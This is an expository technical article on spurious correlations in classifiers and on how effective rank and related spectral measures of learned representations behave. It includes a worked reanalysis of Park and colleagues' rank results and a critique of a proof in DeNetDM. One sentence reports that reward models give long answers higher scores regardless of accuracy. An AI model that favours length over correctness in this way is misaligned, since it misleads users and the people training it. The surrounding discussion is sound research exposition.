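# Spurious correlations and the effective rank of neural network representations

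## Spurious correlations and learned representations

A spurious correlation is a link between the label and a property of the input that holds in the training data, even though the property does not determine the label. The usual example is Waterbirds, an image dataset built to study the problem, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most of the 4,795 training images show the bird on the background one would expect. Only 184 show a landbird on water, and only 56 show a waterbird on land. A classifier that used only the background would be right on about 95% of these images but wrong on every waterbird on land.

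In Waterbirds, the background is a spurious attribute, meaning a property of the input that correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. The bird's shape does determine the label, so it is the core attribute. An image is bias-aligned if its background matches the type of bird, and bias-conflicting if it does not, as with a landbird on water. The bias ratio is the share of training samples that are bias-aligned, which is 95% for Waterbirds. Some papers instead report the share of bias-conflicting samples, which is 5% for the same dataset.

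Researchers have studied this failure under several names, among them shortcut learning, group robustness and the Clever Hans effect. Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but relied on the questioner's facial expressions, and could not answer without seeing the face (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024). *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) surveys modern examples. Networks for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens that differ between hospitals. Reward models, which score a language model's answers so that training can favour the better ones, tend to give long answers higher scores whether or not they are accurate. One robot controller moved towards a drawer when its instructions did not involve drawers, because drawers had appeared so often in its training.

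Neural networks can learn even rare spurious correlations. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a fixed pattern to a few training images from one class, in datasets of at least 50,000 images. One to three such images could be enough to make the network give that class a noticeably higher probability when the pattern appeared on test images. The research on rank mostly concerns correlations that cover nearly all of the data.

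### Training and measures of accuracy

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over the training samples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where f(xᵢ) is the network's output for the i-th input, yᵢ is the correct label and ℓ measures the error. Every sample has the same weight, so the 240 bias-conflicting images in Waterbirds make up only 5% of the terms in the average.

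To see what ERM does to rare cases, researchers divide the data into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious attribute, which gives four groups in Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built Waterbirds and trained a standard image network on it with ERM (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). On test images, the network reached 97.3% average accuracy but only 60.0% worst-group accuracy, although it had classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. It must have fitted many of those rare images in a way that did not generalise, probably by memorising them. The network must also have used more than the background, since a classifier that used only the background would have a worst-group accuracy of zero.

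Two other common measures are bias-conflicting accuracy, which is the accuracy on bias-conflicting samples only, and unbiased accuracy, which is the accuracy on a test set where the spurious attribute is no longer correlated with the label. A poor unbiased accuracy is harder to recognise when there are few classes. A classifier that uses only colour scores about 10% with ten classes and ten equally common colours. With two classes and two backgrounds, a classifier that uses only the background scores 50%, which looks respectable even though the classifier knows nothing about the core attribute. For this reason, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021) dropped the bias-aligned half of a two-class test set of faces in *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*.

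The two rare groups hardly affect the 97.3% average accuracy. The Waterbirds test set places each kind of bird equally often on land and on water, but Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training set when they compute the average.

### The datasets

Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits, with each of the ten digits tied to a colour. The digit's shape is the core attribute and the colour is the spurious one. Lee and colleagues coloured the strokes and made versions with 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5% bias-conflicting samples (bias ratios of 99.5%, 99%, 98% and 95%). In *Self-Supervised Debiasing Using Low Rank Regularization*, Park, Jung and colleagues (2022) used the same four ratios but coloured the background.

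Corrupted CIFAR-10 applies the same design to small photographs of objects and animals in ten classes. Each class is paired with one kind of image corruption, such as frost or a change in brightness. The object is the core attribute and the corruption is the spurious one.

Experimenters set the bias ratio in both datasets, so they can measure how the damage grows as it rises. Park and colleagues measured the unbiased accuracy of ERM networks at each ratio. Their "unbiased" training set has a bias ratio of 10%, because a colour picked at random from ten matches the digit one time in ten.

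| Bias ratio of the training set | Colored MNIST, unbiased accuracy (%) | Corrupted CIFAR-10, unbiased accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (random) | 99.87 | 78.71 |
| 95% | 88.27 | 46.15 |
| 98% | 68.13 | 34.18 |
| 99% | 36.21 | 26.76 |
| 99.5% | 13.61 | 20.94 |

At 99.5%, the digit classifier does little better than one that uses only colour, partly because so few distinct bias-conflicting images remain. Lee and colleagues separately varied the number of distinct bias-conflicting images in Colored MNIST and how often training used them, and found that having more of these images helped more than repeating a few. Unbiased accuracy was 67.19% when bias-conflicting images filled half of every training batch but came from the small pool in the 1% dataset. It was 77.97% when they made up only 1% of each batch but came from the larger pool in the 5% dataset.

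The three remaining datasets have a fixed bias. For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from another, using oceans and lakes for water and two kinds of forest for land. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces, labeled by whether the hair is blond, and the spurious attribute is whether the person is male or female. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious attribute is whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", which the people who wrote the contradictions often used. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the size of every group.

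| Dataset | Group | Training samples | Test samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| | Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| | Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| CelebA | Woman, not blond | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| | Man, not blond | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| | Woman, blond | 22,880 | 2,480 |
| | Man, blond | 1,387 | 180 |
| MultiNLI | Contradiction, no negation | 57,498 | 34,597 |
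| | Contradiction, negation | 11,158 | 6,655 |
| | Entailment, no negation | 67,376 | 40,496 |
| | Entailment, negation | 1,521 | 886 |
| | Neutral, no negation | 66,630 | 39,930 |
| | Neutral, negation | 1,992 | 1,148 |

The counts show that an attribute can track the label in quite different ways. In Waterbirds, both land and water backgrounds predict the label. In CelebA, about 94% of blond people are women, but most women are not blond, and predicting blond for every woman and not blond for every man would be correct on only 55% of the training set. In MultiNLI, about three quarters of examples with a negation word are contradictions, but the absence of a negation word is only weakly predictive of the label. A single bias ratio therefore describes Waterbirds and the two ten-class datasets well, but CelebA and MultiNLI poorly. ERM still does badly on the rare groups of the latter two.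 Sagawa and colleagues report 94.8% average and 41.1% worst-group accuracy for CelebA, and 82.5% and 65.7% for MultiNLI.

### Representations and their singular values

All of these measures concern a network's answers, but researchers who study rank examine what the network computes before it answers. Each layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers into another, and the list at a hidden layer is the network's representation of the input. Researchers usually study the last hidden layer. The classifier on top of it computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation for each class, and the class with the largest sum is the answer. Any information that affects the answer must therefore be present in the representation in some form, but the representation can also contain information to which the classifier gives almost no weight. To find out what information a representation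 contains, researchers train a new linear classifier on it, called a linear probe, while keeping the rest of the network frozen.

Feeding n inputs through the network gives n representations, each a list of d numbers. These representations form the rows of an n × d matrix Z. In Park and colleagues' network for Colored MNIST, d is 256. The rows are n points in d-dimensional space. This cloud of points may spread out in all directions like a ball, or it may be long and thin.

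Singular values measure how far the points extend from the origin in different directions. For any direction through the origin, we can sum the squares of the points' coordinates along it. The first singular value, σ₁, is the square root of the largest such sum. The second, σ₂, is defined the same way, but using only directions perpendicular to the one that gave σ₁, and the process continues until no directions remain. The ordinary rank of the matrix is the number of nonzero singular values. In a trained network few of them are exactly zero, so it is more useful to look at how fast they shrink.

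Many papers instead work with the covariance matrix of the representations, which records how much each pair of components varies together. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) define simple features as those associated with its large eigenvalues. The two descriptions are nearly interchangeable. If one first subtracts the mean from each column of Z, the covariance matrix is ZᵀZ/(n − 1), and its eigenvalues, which are the variances along the same perpendicular directions, are λᵢ = σᵢ²/(n − 1). Without that subtraction, the singular values also reflect the mean's distance from the origin, which can inflate the first one considerably.

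The singular values of a representation depend on the images as well as on the network. Suppose a network represents each image with two numbers. The first is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the second is +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. The dataset has 1,000 images, with equal numbers of each bird and of each background. If bird and background agree in half of the images, the variance is about 1 in every direction and both singular values are 31.6. If they agree in 95% of the images, the correlation between the two numbers is 0.9. The variance is then about 1.9 along the diagonal where the numbers agree and 0.1 along the diagonal where they differ, and the singular values are 43.6 and 10.0. The network is the same in both cases and encodes the bird equally well.

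### The claim about rank

Park and colleagues trained networks on Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10 at increasing bias ratios and computed the effective rank of the representations. This measure is based on the entropy of the singular values, and is high when they are nearly equal and low when a few dominate. The effective rank fell as the bias ratio rose, in both convolutional networks and vision transformers. Park and colleagues concluded that spurious correlations lead networks to learn representations of lower effective rank.

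Both datasets are artificial, and the pattern may not hold where nobody controls the bias. Its cause is also unclear. A network might discard the core attribute once the spurious one suffices, or keep it but encode it faintly. Some of the fall could also come from the data, as the two-number example shows. What a low effective rank reveals about a network depends on which of these explanations hold, as does whether it could be used to detect a spurious correlation that nobody had thought to look for. The explanations also matter for methods that use the link. Park and colleagues lower the rank on purpose, to make a model so biased that its mistakes point to the bias-conflicting samples, whereas Holstege and colleagues even out the spectrum so that a linear probe no longer favours the dominant directions.

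## Effective rank and other measures of dimension

The ordinary rank of a matrix, its number of nonzero singular values, is of little use for describing measured data. Suppose 1,000 representations of 256 numbers each lie exactly on a line through the origin, so that their matrix has rank 1. Adding random noise of one part in a million to every number raises the rank to 256, although the points barely move. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) point out in *RankMe* that rounding errors alone can distort the rank.

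One remedy is the thresholded rank, which counts only the singular values above a cutoff. A standard rule sets the cutoff at σ₁ × max(n, d) × ε, where ε is about 10⁻⁷ for 32-bit numbers. For 25,600 representations of 2,048 numbers each, the cutoff is about 0.26% of the largest singular value. This deals with rounding errors, but it counts a direction just above the cutoff as much as the strongest one and ignores a direction just below it.

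### Effective rank

Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a continuous measure instead. They worked on signal processing, where some problems require adjusting parameters until a matrix loses rank. Gradient descent improves parameters in small steps, so it cannot minimise a quantity that takes only whole-number values. Roy and Vetterli's definition has three steps, shown here for a matrix with singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1.

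1. Divide each singular value by the sum of them all, pₖ = σₖ / Σσⱼ. The sum is 13, so the shares are 0.769, 0.077, 0.077 and 0.077.
2. Compute the Shannon entropy of these shares, H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, counting 0 ln 0 as zero. The result, 0.79, is the spectral entropy.
3. Raise e to that power. The effective rank is e^0.79 = 2.21.

Del Giudice (2020) describes effective dimensionality as the equivalent number of perpendicular dimensions with equal variance. Similarly, an effective rank of 2.21 means that the singular values are about as spread out as 2.21 equal ones.

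The effective rank lies between 1 and the ordinary rank. It equals 1 when only one singular value is nonzero, and equals the ordinary rank when all the nonzero singular values are equal. Rotating the points or multiplying them all by a constant does not change it, but stretching some directions more than others does.

Correlation lowers the effective rank. Roy and Vetterli illustrate this with a 4 × 4 correlation matrix for four variables arranged in a ring, where neighbours have correlation ρ and opposite variables have correlation ρ². The ordinary rank is 4 for any ρ strictly between −1 and 1. Their formula gives an effective rank of 4 at ρ = 0, 3.08 at ρ = 0.5 and 1.49 at ρ = 0.9.

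They also connect the measure to compression, using a 1960 result by L. L. Campbell. Take R independent random vectors with M components each, and form every product of one component from each vector. Describing these products exactly takes M^R coefficients. Campbell showed that a smaller number K is enough for the error to vanish as R grows, and that K^(1/R) tends to the exponential of the entropy. The effective rank is therefore the average number of significant directions per vector. In this argument the shares pₖ are shares of variance, but the singular values of a representation matrix Z are proportional to standard deviations. The compression reading therefore applies to the effective rank of the covariance matrix, not to that of Z.

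Some papers stop at step 2. *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks* (Huh, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023), which studies how depth affects rank, leaves out the exponential and calls the entropy itself the effective rank, as do Park and colleagues. This doesn't change which of two networks has the higher value, but it does change the scale. For 256-dimensional representations, the entropy runs from 0 to 5.55 and the effective rank from 1 to 256. A seemingly small drop in entropy from 4 to 3 means that the effective rank has fallen from 55 to 20.

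### Alternatives on the same example

The participation ratio, popular in neuroscience, is (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. It equals D when D eigenvalues are the same and the rest are zero. The stable rank is Σσ² / σ₁², the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them. Garrido and colleagues use the effective rank to score self-supervised networks, which learn from data without labels, and call it RankMe. Their formula differs only in adding a tiny constant to each share for numerical stability.

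The table shows all of these measures for the same four singular values. We assume the data have mean zero, so the eigenvalues are proportional to 100, 1, 1 and 1.

| Measure | Works on | Value for 10, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rank | Singular values | 4 |
| Thresholded rank, cutoff at 20% of the largest | Singular values | 1 |
| Spectral entropy | Singular values | 0.79 |
| Effective rank, RankMe | Singular values | 2.21 |
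| Effective rank of the covariance matrix | Squared singular values | 1.18 |
| Participation ratio | Squared singular values | 1.06 |
| Stable rank | Squared singular values | 1.03 |

The measures disagree mostly because some of them square the singular values. The strongest direction accounts for 77% of the sum of the singular values but 97% of the sum of their squares, so any measure based on squares gives a dimension close to one.

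The remaining differences come from how heavily each formula weights the largest shares. *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) treats the exponential of the entropy and the participation ratio as members of one family, (Σpᵢ^α)^(1/(1−α)). Setting α to 0 gives the ordinary rank, letting it tend to 1 gives the exponential of the entropy, setting it to 2 gives the participation ratio, and letting it grow without limit gives the stable rank. A larger α never gives a larger value on the same shares. For the covariance eigenvalues in the example, the four measures are 4, 1.18, 1.06 and 1.03 in order of increasing α.

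*Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) reports both stable rank and effective rank, because stable rank mostly reflects how dominant the top direction is, while effective rank reflects how the rest is spread. If the singular values change from 10, 1, 1, 1 to 10, √3, 0, 0, the stable rank remains at 1.03, but the effective rank falls from 2.21 to 1.52. This difference matters for spurious correlations because a network that encoded the core attribute only faintly would do so in directions with small singular values, which barely affect measures based on squared singular values.

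The name "effective rank" is therefore ambiguous even among papers that cite Roy and Vetterli. The same four values give 2.21 with their formula, 0.79 without the exponential, and 1.18 with the formula applied to the covariance matrix. *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (Santoso, Fadil and colleagues, 2026) uses the covariance matrix.

### Choices that change the number

Subtracting the mean can matter more than the choice of formula. If the singular value of 10 in the example comes entirely from the mean's distance from the origin, subtracting the mean leaves 1, 1 and 1, and the effective rank rises from 2.21 to 3. Large means are common because many hidden layers end by setting negative numbers to zero. Park and colleagues define the effective rank on Z itself, and mention subtracting the mean only for the correlation matrix in their rank loss, the training term they use to lower the rank. Their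 effective ranks may therefore partly reflect the mean.

Huh and colleagues start from a Gram matrix, which records how similar each pair of inputs is, instead of from Z. If similarity is the dot product, the Gram matrix is ZZᵀ, and its nonzero singular values are the squares of those of Z. The spectral entropy in the example would then be 0.16 instead of 0.79. Huh and colleagues use cosine similarity, which first scales every representation to length one, so that inputs with long representations do not dominate. They report consistent results with dot products, correlations and a thresholded rank, so their conclusions about depth probably do not depend on this choice. But their values are not on the same scale as Park and colleagues', so the two cannot be compared directly.

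These measures also depend on the width of the layer. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, generated artificial spectra with 100 to 5,000 dimensions, in which the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−α). RankMe and stable rank both grew with the number of dimensions. Dividing by that number did not remove the dependence on width when the eigenvalues decayed. With α = 1, the stable rank is 5.2 for 100 dimensions and 9.1 for 5,000, so after division the wider representation scores 28 times lower. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) divides the entropy by ln d instead, which puts it between 0 and 1 for any width.

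Effective rank can also differ between layers of the same network. Garrido and colleagues computed RankMe on the output of the projector, a set of extra layers that researchers discard after self-supervised training. Arputharaj and colleagues used the layer before the projector, because published models usually don't include the projector.

The choice of dataset causes the most trouble in research on spurious correlations, because the same network can have a different effective rank on different images. The two-number network described earlier has an effective rank of 2 on images where bird and background agree half of the time, but 1.62 on images where they agree 95% of the time. Garrido and colleagues saw a similar effect in real networks. The effective rank was about 50% lower on other image collections than on ImageNet, the collection used for training, while the thresholded rank hardly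 changed. They suggest that some features were less common in the other images, which shrank the corresponding singular values without removing them. A comparison between a network trained on biased data and one trained on unbiased data should therefore use the same images for both, preferably ones in which the spurious attribute is uncorrelated with the label.

The effective rank of a mixed dataset cannot be worked out from the effective ranks of its groups. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) notes that covariance matrices add up when groups are pooled, but effective ranks do not. Suppose one group of images varies only along one direction, a second group varies only along another, and the group means differ along a third. Each group has an effective rank of 1, and so does the difference between the means, but the pooled data can have an effective rank of 3.

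### Errors from small samples

With n inputs, a representation matrix has at most n − 1 nonzero singular values once the mean is gone, so a small sample forces a low rank. The bias remains when n is much larger than that limit would suggest. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, worked it out for the participation ratio. If the true value is γ and the experimenter records Q neurons for P inputs, the measured value is roughly given by

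1/γ_measured ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ.

The approximation assumes that P, Q and γ are large and that no input or neuron is much more active than the others. With 200 inputs, 100 neurons and a true value of 50, it predicts a measured value of about 29.

In an artificial network one can record every neuron, so the error comes mainly from the limited number of inputs, which is still a problem for datasets with rare groups. Suppose two groups in Waterbirds both have a true participation ratio of 50. The same formula without the neuron term gives a measured ratio of about 49 for the 3,498 images of landbirds on land, and about 26 for the 56 images of waterbirds on land. Someone comparing the two could easily conclude, wrongly, that the network represents the rare group more simply.

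Chun and colleagues trace the bias to sums in which the same input or neuron appears more than once, and their corrected estimator averages only over distinct inputs and neurons. They tested it on representations from the language model Llama 3, each made up of 4,096 numbers, using up to 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected participation ratio was far too low in every layer. It still rose towards the middle layers and then fell, but it hid finer differences between layers.

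Their correction does not cover the entropy-based effective rank. Gupta (2026) derives a bias for that measure in *The Geometry of Saturation*. The bias usually lowers the estimate and shrinks in proportion to 1/K, where K is the number of samples per class. A downward bias is plausible, but the derivation needs checking, because Gupta also wrongly claims that no invertible linear transformation can change the effective rank. Whitening, which gives every direction the same variance, is such a transformation and raises the effective rank of the covariance matrix to its maximum.

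Researchers use many samples, or at least the same number for each side of a comparison. Garrido and colleagues found that 10,000 images gave more than 95% of the final value for 2,048-dimensional outputs, and used 25,600 to be safe. The entropy-based measure needed more images than the thresholded rank to settle. *NeuroLens* (2026), a study of brain recordings, samples the same number of trials from each day before comparing effective ranks. Equal sampling makes the bias more similar on both sides but does not remove it.

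### Neural collapse

Ordinary training can also produce a low rank without any spurious correlation. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied classifiers that keep training after they classify every training image correctly. The representations of each class shrink almost to a single point, the class mean. They called this neural collapse. The class means also approach a symmetric arrangement in which all are equally far from the overall mean and from one another. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) stresses that the process is gradual and starts before the training error reaches zero.

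Complete collapse limits the rank. If every image of a class has the same representation, a dataset with C classes has only C distinct points. Subtracting the overall mean makes their weighted sum zero, so they span at most C − 1 directions. In the symmetric arrangement with classes of equal size, these directions have equal variance and the effective rank is exactly C − 1. The limit is 9 for the ten digits of Colored MNIST and 1 for the two classes of Waterbirds, however wide the layer. It is the same for biased and unbiased training data.

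Networks may approach this ceiling slowly by some measures and quickly by others. Suppose a 256-dimensional representation of ten classes has nine singular values of 1 and 247 of 0.01. The 247 weak directions hold less than 0.3% of the variance, and the participation ratio is 9.05, but the effective rank is 31. As further training shrinks these directions, the effective rank can fall from 31 to 9 while the variance hardly changes. Two networks trained for the same time may be at different stages of this decline, for example because one fitted its training data sooner. Huh and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing nonlinear networks once they have reached zero training error.

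The ceiling applies to the images on which the representations collapse. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows a standard image network whose representations collapse on its training images but not on test images. It is therefore better to compare ranks on held-out images, though this does not entirely remove the influence of collapse.

Collapse can also happen in earlier layers. Zangrando, Deidda and colleagues (2024) prove in *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias* that this limits the rank of the weights in later layers when the network is trained with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Once training has settled, the gradient of the penalty cancels the gradient of the loss, so each weight matrix is proportional to its loss gradient. Each data point contributes a matrix of rank at most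 1 to that gradient. If the representations and labels at some layer form only K distinct points, the gradient for any later layer has rank at most K, and so do the weights. If the clusters are tight but not single points, the weights are close to a matrix of rank K, with an error bound that grows with the spread of the clusters and shrinks with the strength of the weight decay.

### What the measures leave out

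All these measures depend only on the singular values, which do not show what any direction encodes. A network that encodes the background strongly and the bird weakly can have the same effective rank as one that does the reverse.

A high rank does not guarantee that the representation contains anything useful. Santoso and colleagues prove this with a construction in which each input consists of some content and a list of independent random numbers, and the network outputs only the random numbers. Its representations vary equally in all directions, so they have the highest possible effective rank, but they contain no information about the content.

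Raising the effective rank can make a representation better for one task and worse for another. Suppose a representation has two independent directions with variances 1.8 and 0.2, and a linear model predicts a target from it under a fixed penalty on large coefficients. The penalty limits how much the model can use weak directions, because they need large coefficients. Changing the variances to 1.2 and 0.8 raises the effective rank of the covariance matrix from 1.38 to 1.96. If the target depends on the weaker direction, the error falls from 0.69 to 0.31. If it depends on the stronger one, the error rises from 0.13 to 0.21. Both versions of the representation contain the same information, and with a negligible penalty the difference in error would disappear.

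Rank may still be related to quality, because a linear classifier cannot produce outputs of much higher rank than its inputs. A representation with too few directions therefore limits what the classifier can fit. Garrido and colleagues tested this on 110 self-supervised networks and found that those with higher effective rank generally did better, though they call high rank necessary but not sufficient and advise comparing only runs of the same training method. By their argument, increasing the rank stops improving training accuracy once the rank exceeds the number of classes, which is only two for the two-class datasets used to study spurious correlations.

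The relationship is weaker across more varied networks. Arputharaj and colleagues compared RankMe with the accuracy of linear classifiers for 260 vision models on six datasets, and found rank correlations between 0.09 and 0.46. After they divided RankMe by the width of the representation, none of the six correlations was clearly positive, and one was −0.55. Much of the original relationship may therefore exist because wider models tend to do better.

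Santoso and colleagues give a more striking example with two networks trained to represent corrupted text. One learned to give matching representations to different versions of the same text, and the other to recover the original characters. Their effective ranks were nearly identical, but the researchers could recover the original text, position by position, 13.5% of the time with one network and 98.8% with the other. They computed the ranks after averaging over positions, which discards some information about order, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates how much information effective rank can leave out.

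## Why effective rank falls as a spurious correlation strengthens

Most of the evidence that spurious correlations lower effective rank comes from experiments by Park and colleagues, whose results allow two explanations. Training may have led the biased networks to encode less, or the images may have varied in fewer independent ways to begin with.

### The measurements

For Colored MNIST, Park and colleagues trained a small network with three convolutional layers and a linear classifier for 2,000 steps at each bias ratio, from 10% (random colours) to 99.5%. They then computed the spectral entropy of each network's last hidden layer representations on a batch of images. The entropy fell as the bias ratio rose.

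The same happened on Corrupted CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer convolutional network, and on both datasets with a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and lets each patch's representation depend on all the others. The effect is therefore not limited to colour or to convolutional networks.

Park and colleagues also compared a Colored MNIST network trained with random colours to one trained at a bias ratio of 99%. They computed the correlation between every pair of components in each network's representation, then used a clustering algorithm to put similar components next to each other. Blocks of strongly correlated components stood out more clearly in the biased network. The components in such a block rise and fall together from image to image, so they carry much the same information.

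The other comparison was of the singular values themselves, each divided by the largest in its network. The top few were about as large in the biased network as in the unbiased one, or larger, but most of the rest shrank much faster in the biased network. This kind of change lowers effective rank but has little effect on measures based on squared singular values. Park and colleagues expect the change to hurt classification, because earlier work on transfer learning found that the information needed to tell classes apart is spread over many directions, including weak ones.

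They also report the sum of the singular values divided by the number of dimensions. On Colored MNIST this was 2.47 with random colours, 2.56 at a bias ratio of 95%, 2.59 at 99% and 2.46 at 99.5%. The sum barely changed, so the fall in entropy reflects a change in how the total is distributed across directions. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 the figure dropped from 7.12 to 5.92 at 95%, but rose to 6.51 at 99.5%. Using this sum in place of effective rank would therefore miss the trend on Colored MNIST and partly reverse it on Corrupted CIFAR-10.

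Park and colleagues published the effective ranks only as plotted curves, so it is hard to say how large the fall was. More seriously, they define Z as the representations of "a batch of n samples from a dataset" but do not say how large the batch was or whether its images had the same bias as the training set. If each network received images like those it was trained on, the biased networks also received less varied images.

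Independent replications are hard to find. *Rank-Guided Pseudo-Bias Learning for Robust Black-Box Adaptation* (2026) treats effective rank as a proxy for how biased a representation is. Its supplement cites Park and colleagues' result to explain the link, but does not measure the rank again at different bias ratios. Other papers that rely on the link mostly use it to build methods, which can work even if the explanation behind them is wrong.

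### How much of the fall could come from the images

A simple calculation, which does not come from any of these papers, shows how much the effective rank can fall even without a network. Describe each image in Colored MNIST by 20 numbers. The first ten represent the digit, with a 1 for the digit in the image and 0 for the other nine, and the last ten represent the colour in the same way. Suppose that all digits are equally common, and that when the colour does not match the digit, the other nine colours are equally likely. Then subtract from each number its mean over all images.

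If the colours are random, the matrix of these descriptions has 18 equal singular values, so its effective rank is 18. The rank is 18 rather than 20 because the ten numbers for the digit always sum to the same value, as do the ten for the colour, which removes one direction from each group.

Now let b be the bias ratio. The correlation between the number for a digit and the number for its matching colour is

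c = (10b − 1)/9,

which is 0 for random colours and 1 when every image is bias-aligned. The 18 singular values split into two groups of nine. In one group, digit and colour vary together, and the singular values are √(1 + c) times what they were with random colours. In the other, digit and colour vary in opposition, and the factor is √(1 − c). Only bias-conflicting images contribute to the second group, so it shrinks as they become rarer.

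| Bias ratio | Nine larger singular values | Nine smaller singular values | Effective rank | Spectral entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (random) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 18.0 | 2.89 |
| 95% | 1.39 | 0.24 | 13.6 | 2.61 |
| 98% | 1.41 | 0.15 | 12.3 | 2.51 |
| 99% | 1.41 | 0.11 | 11.6 | 2.45 |
| 99.5% | 1.41 | 0.07 | 11.0 | 2.40 |
| 100% | 1.41 | 0 | 9.0 | 2.20 |

This reproduces, at least qualitatively, all three of Park and colleagues' observations on Colored MNIST. The effective rank falls steadily. The correlation matrix develops blocks, because at a bias ratio of 99% each digit's number has a correlation of 0.99 with the number for its colour. The leading singular values grow slightly while the others shrink. A network that passed on both attributes would show the same pattern on biased images, even if training on biased data had not changed what it learned.

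The calculation has only 18 directions, whereas dozens of singular values shrank in the real network, but the number of directions depends on the features chosen. A network could also have features for particular combinations of digit and colour, such as a red 7. If we use one number for each of the 100 combinations, and do not subtract the mean, the effective rank is 100 with random colours, about 48 at a bias ratio of 95%, and 28.6 at 99%. It falls because the 90 bias-conflicting combinations all become rare together. A long tail of shrinking singular values is therefore not enough to show that training changed the network.

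The calculation does not show how much of the measured fall came from the images, because a classifier need not pass on both attributes and real digits also vary in slant and thickness, which the code leaves out. It also does not apply to a network tested on images with random colours, where digit and colour are independent whatever the training data looked like. The effect matters only if the batch had some of the training set's bias, and we do not know whether it did.

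### A theorem about bias-aligned samples

According to its abstract, *DeNetDM* (Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha, Kappiyath and colleagues, 2024) formally proves that samples with a spurious correlation lie on a "lower rank manifold" than those without it. The relevant theorem compares the ordinary rank of the bias-aligned samples Xₐ with that of the bias-conflicting samples X꜀. The proof goes roughly as follows.

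1. Every sample consists of core attributes C and spurious attributes B, and nothing else. The two occupy perpendicular directions.
2. The core attributes have the same distribution among the bias-aligned samples, the bias-conflicting samples and the whole dataset. The paper calls such a division of the data stable.
3. Within a class, the spurious attributes of bias-aligned samples hardly vary, so they occupy only a small part of B, called b.
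4. The same holds for all classes together, provided that there are more classes than dimensions in b.
5. Since b is perpendicular to C, the ranks add up, and rank(Xₐ) = rank(C) + rank(b).
6. Among bias-conflicting samples, the spurious attributes are unrelated to the label and fill all of B, so rank(X꜀) = rank(C) + dim(B).
7. Since b is part of B, rank(b) is at most dim(B), and so rank(Xₐ) is at most rank(X꜀).

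The stability condition holds in some of the usual datasets but not in others. In Waterbirds, about 77% of both the bias-aligned and the bias-conflicting training images show landbirds. In CelebA, if we count blond women and men who are not blond as bias-aligned, about 25% of the bias-aligned faces are blond, but only 2% of the bias-conflicting ones are. The imbalance in CelebA has little effect on a statement about ordinary rank, which depends only on which values occur, but it would matter more for effective rank, which also depends on how often they occur.

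The proof goes wrong at step 5. Two attributes can occupy perpendicular directions and still vary together, in which case the combined rank is not the sum of their ranks. For example, the points (1, 1) and (2, 2) vary along both perpendicular axes, but they lie on a single line through the origin, so their matrix has rank 1.

The digit and colour code has the same problem. If we don't subtract the mean, the numbers that encode the digit span 10 dimensions, and so do the numbers that encode the colour. Bias-aligned images include all ten colours, so rank(b) is 10 across all classes.

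| | Bias-aligned images | Bias-conflicting images |
|---|---|---|
| True rank, mean not subtracted | 10 | 19 |
| Rank by the proof's formulas | 20 | 20 |
| True rank, mean subtracted | 9 | 18 |
| Rank by the proof's formulas | 18 | 18 |

The theorem's conclusion is correct here, since the rank is 10 for bias-aligned images and 19 for bias-conflicting ones. But the formula for bias-aligned images gives twice the true rank, because the digit already determines the colour. The formula for bias-conflicting images is one too high when the mean is included, because the digit numbers and the colour numbers both sum to 1 and so share one direction.

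Step 4 carries b over from single classes to the whole dataset, where the colours vary. This doesn't fit another possible reading of rank(b), as the variation of the colour around its average within each class. Under that reading, rank(b) is zero for bias-aligned images, and the formula gives the correct 10.

For this code, the proof can be repaired by using redundancy between the spurious and core parts instead of perpendicular directions. The rank of the combined matrix equals the rank of the core part plus the rank of what remains of the spurious part after subtracting its best linear prediction from the core part. Nothing remains for bias-aligned images, so their rank is 10, while nine dimensions remain for bias-conflicting images, so their rank is 10 + 9 = 19. More generally, if the spurious attribute of bias-aligned samples is an exact linear function of the core attributes, the rank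 of those samples is rank(C), which cannot exceed the rank of the bias-conflicting samples as long as the core part has the same rank in both groups.

The main text also states the theorem as a strict inequality, rank(Xₐ) < rank(X꜀), even though it describes one rank as an upper bound on the other. The appendix proves only rank(Xₐ) ≤ rank(X꜀).

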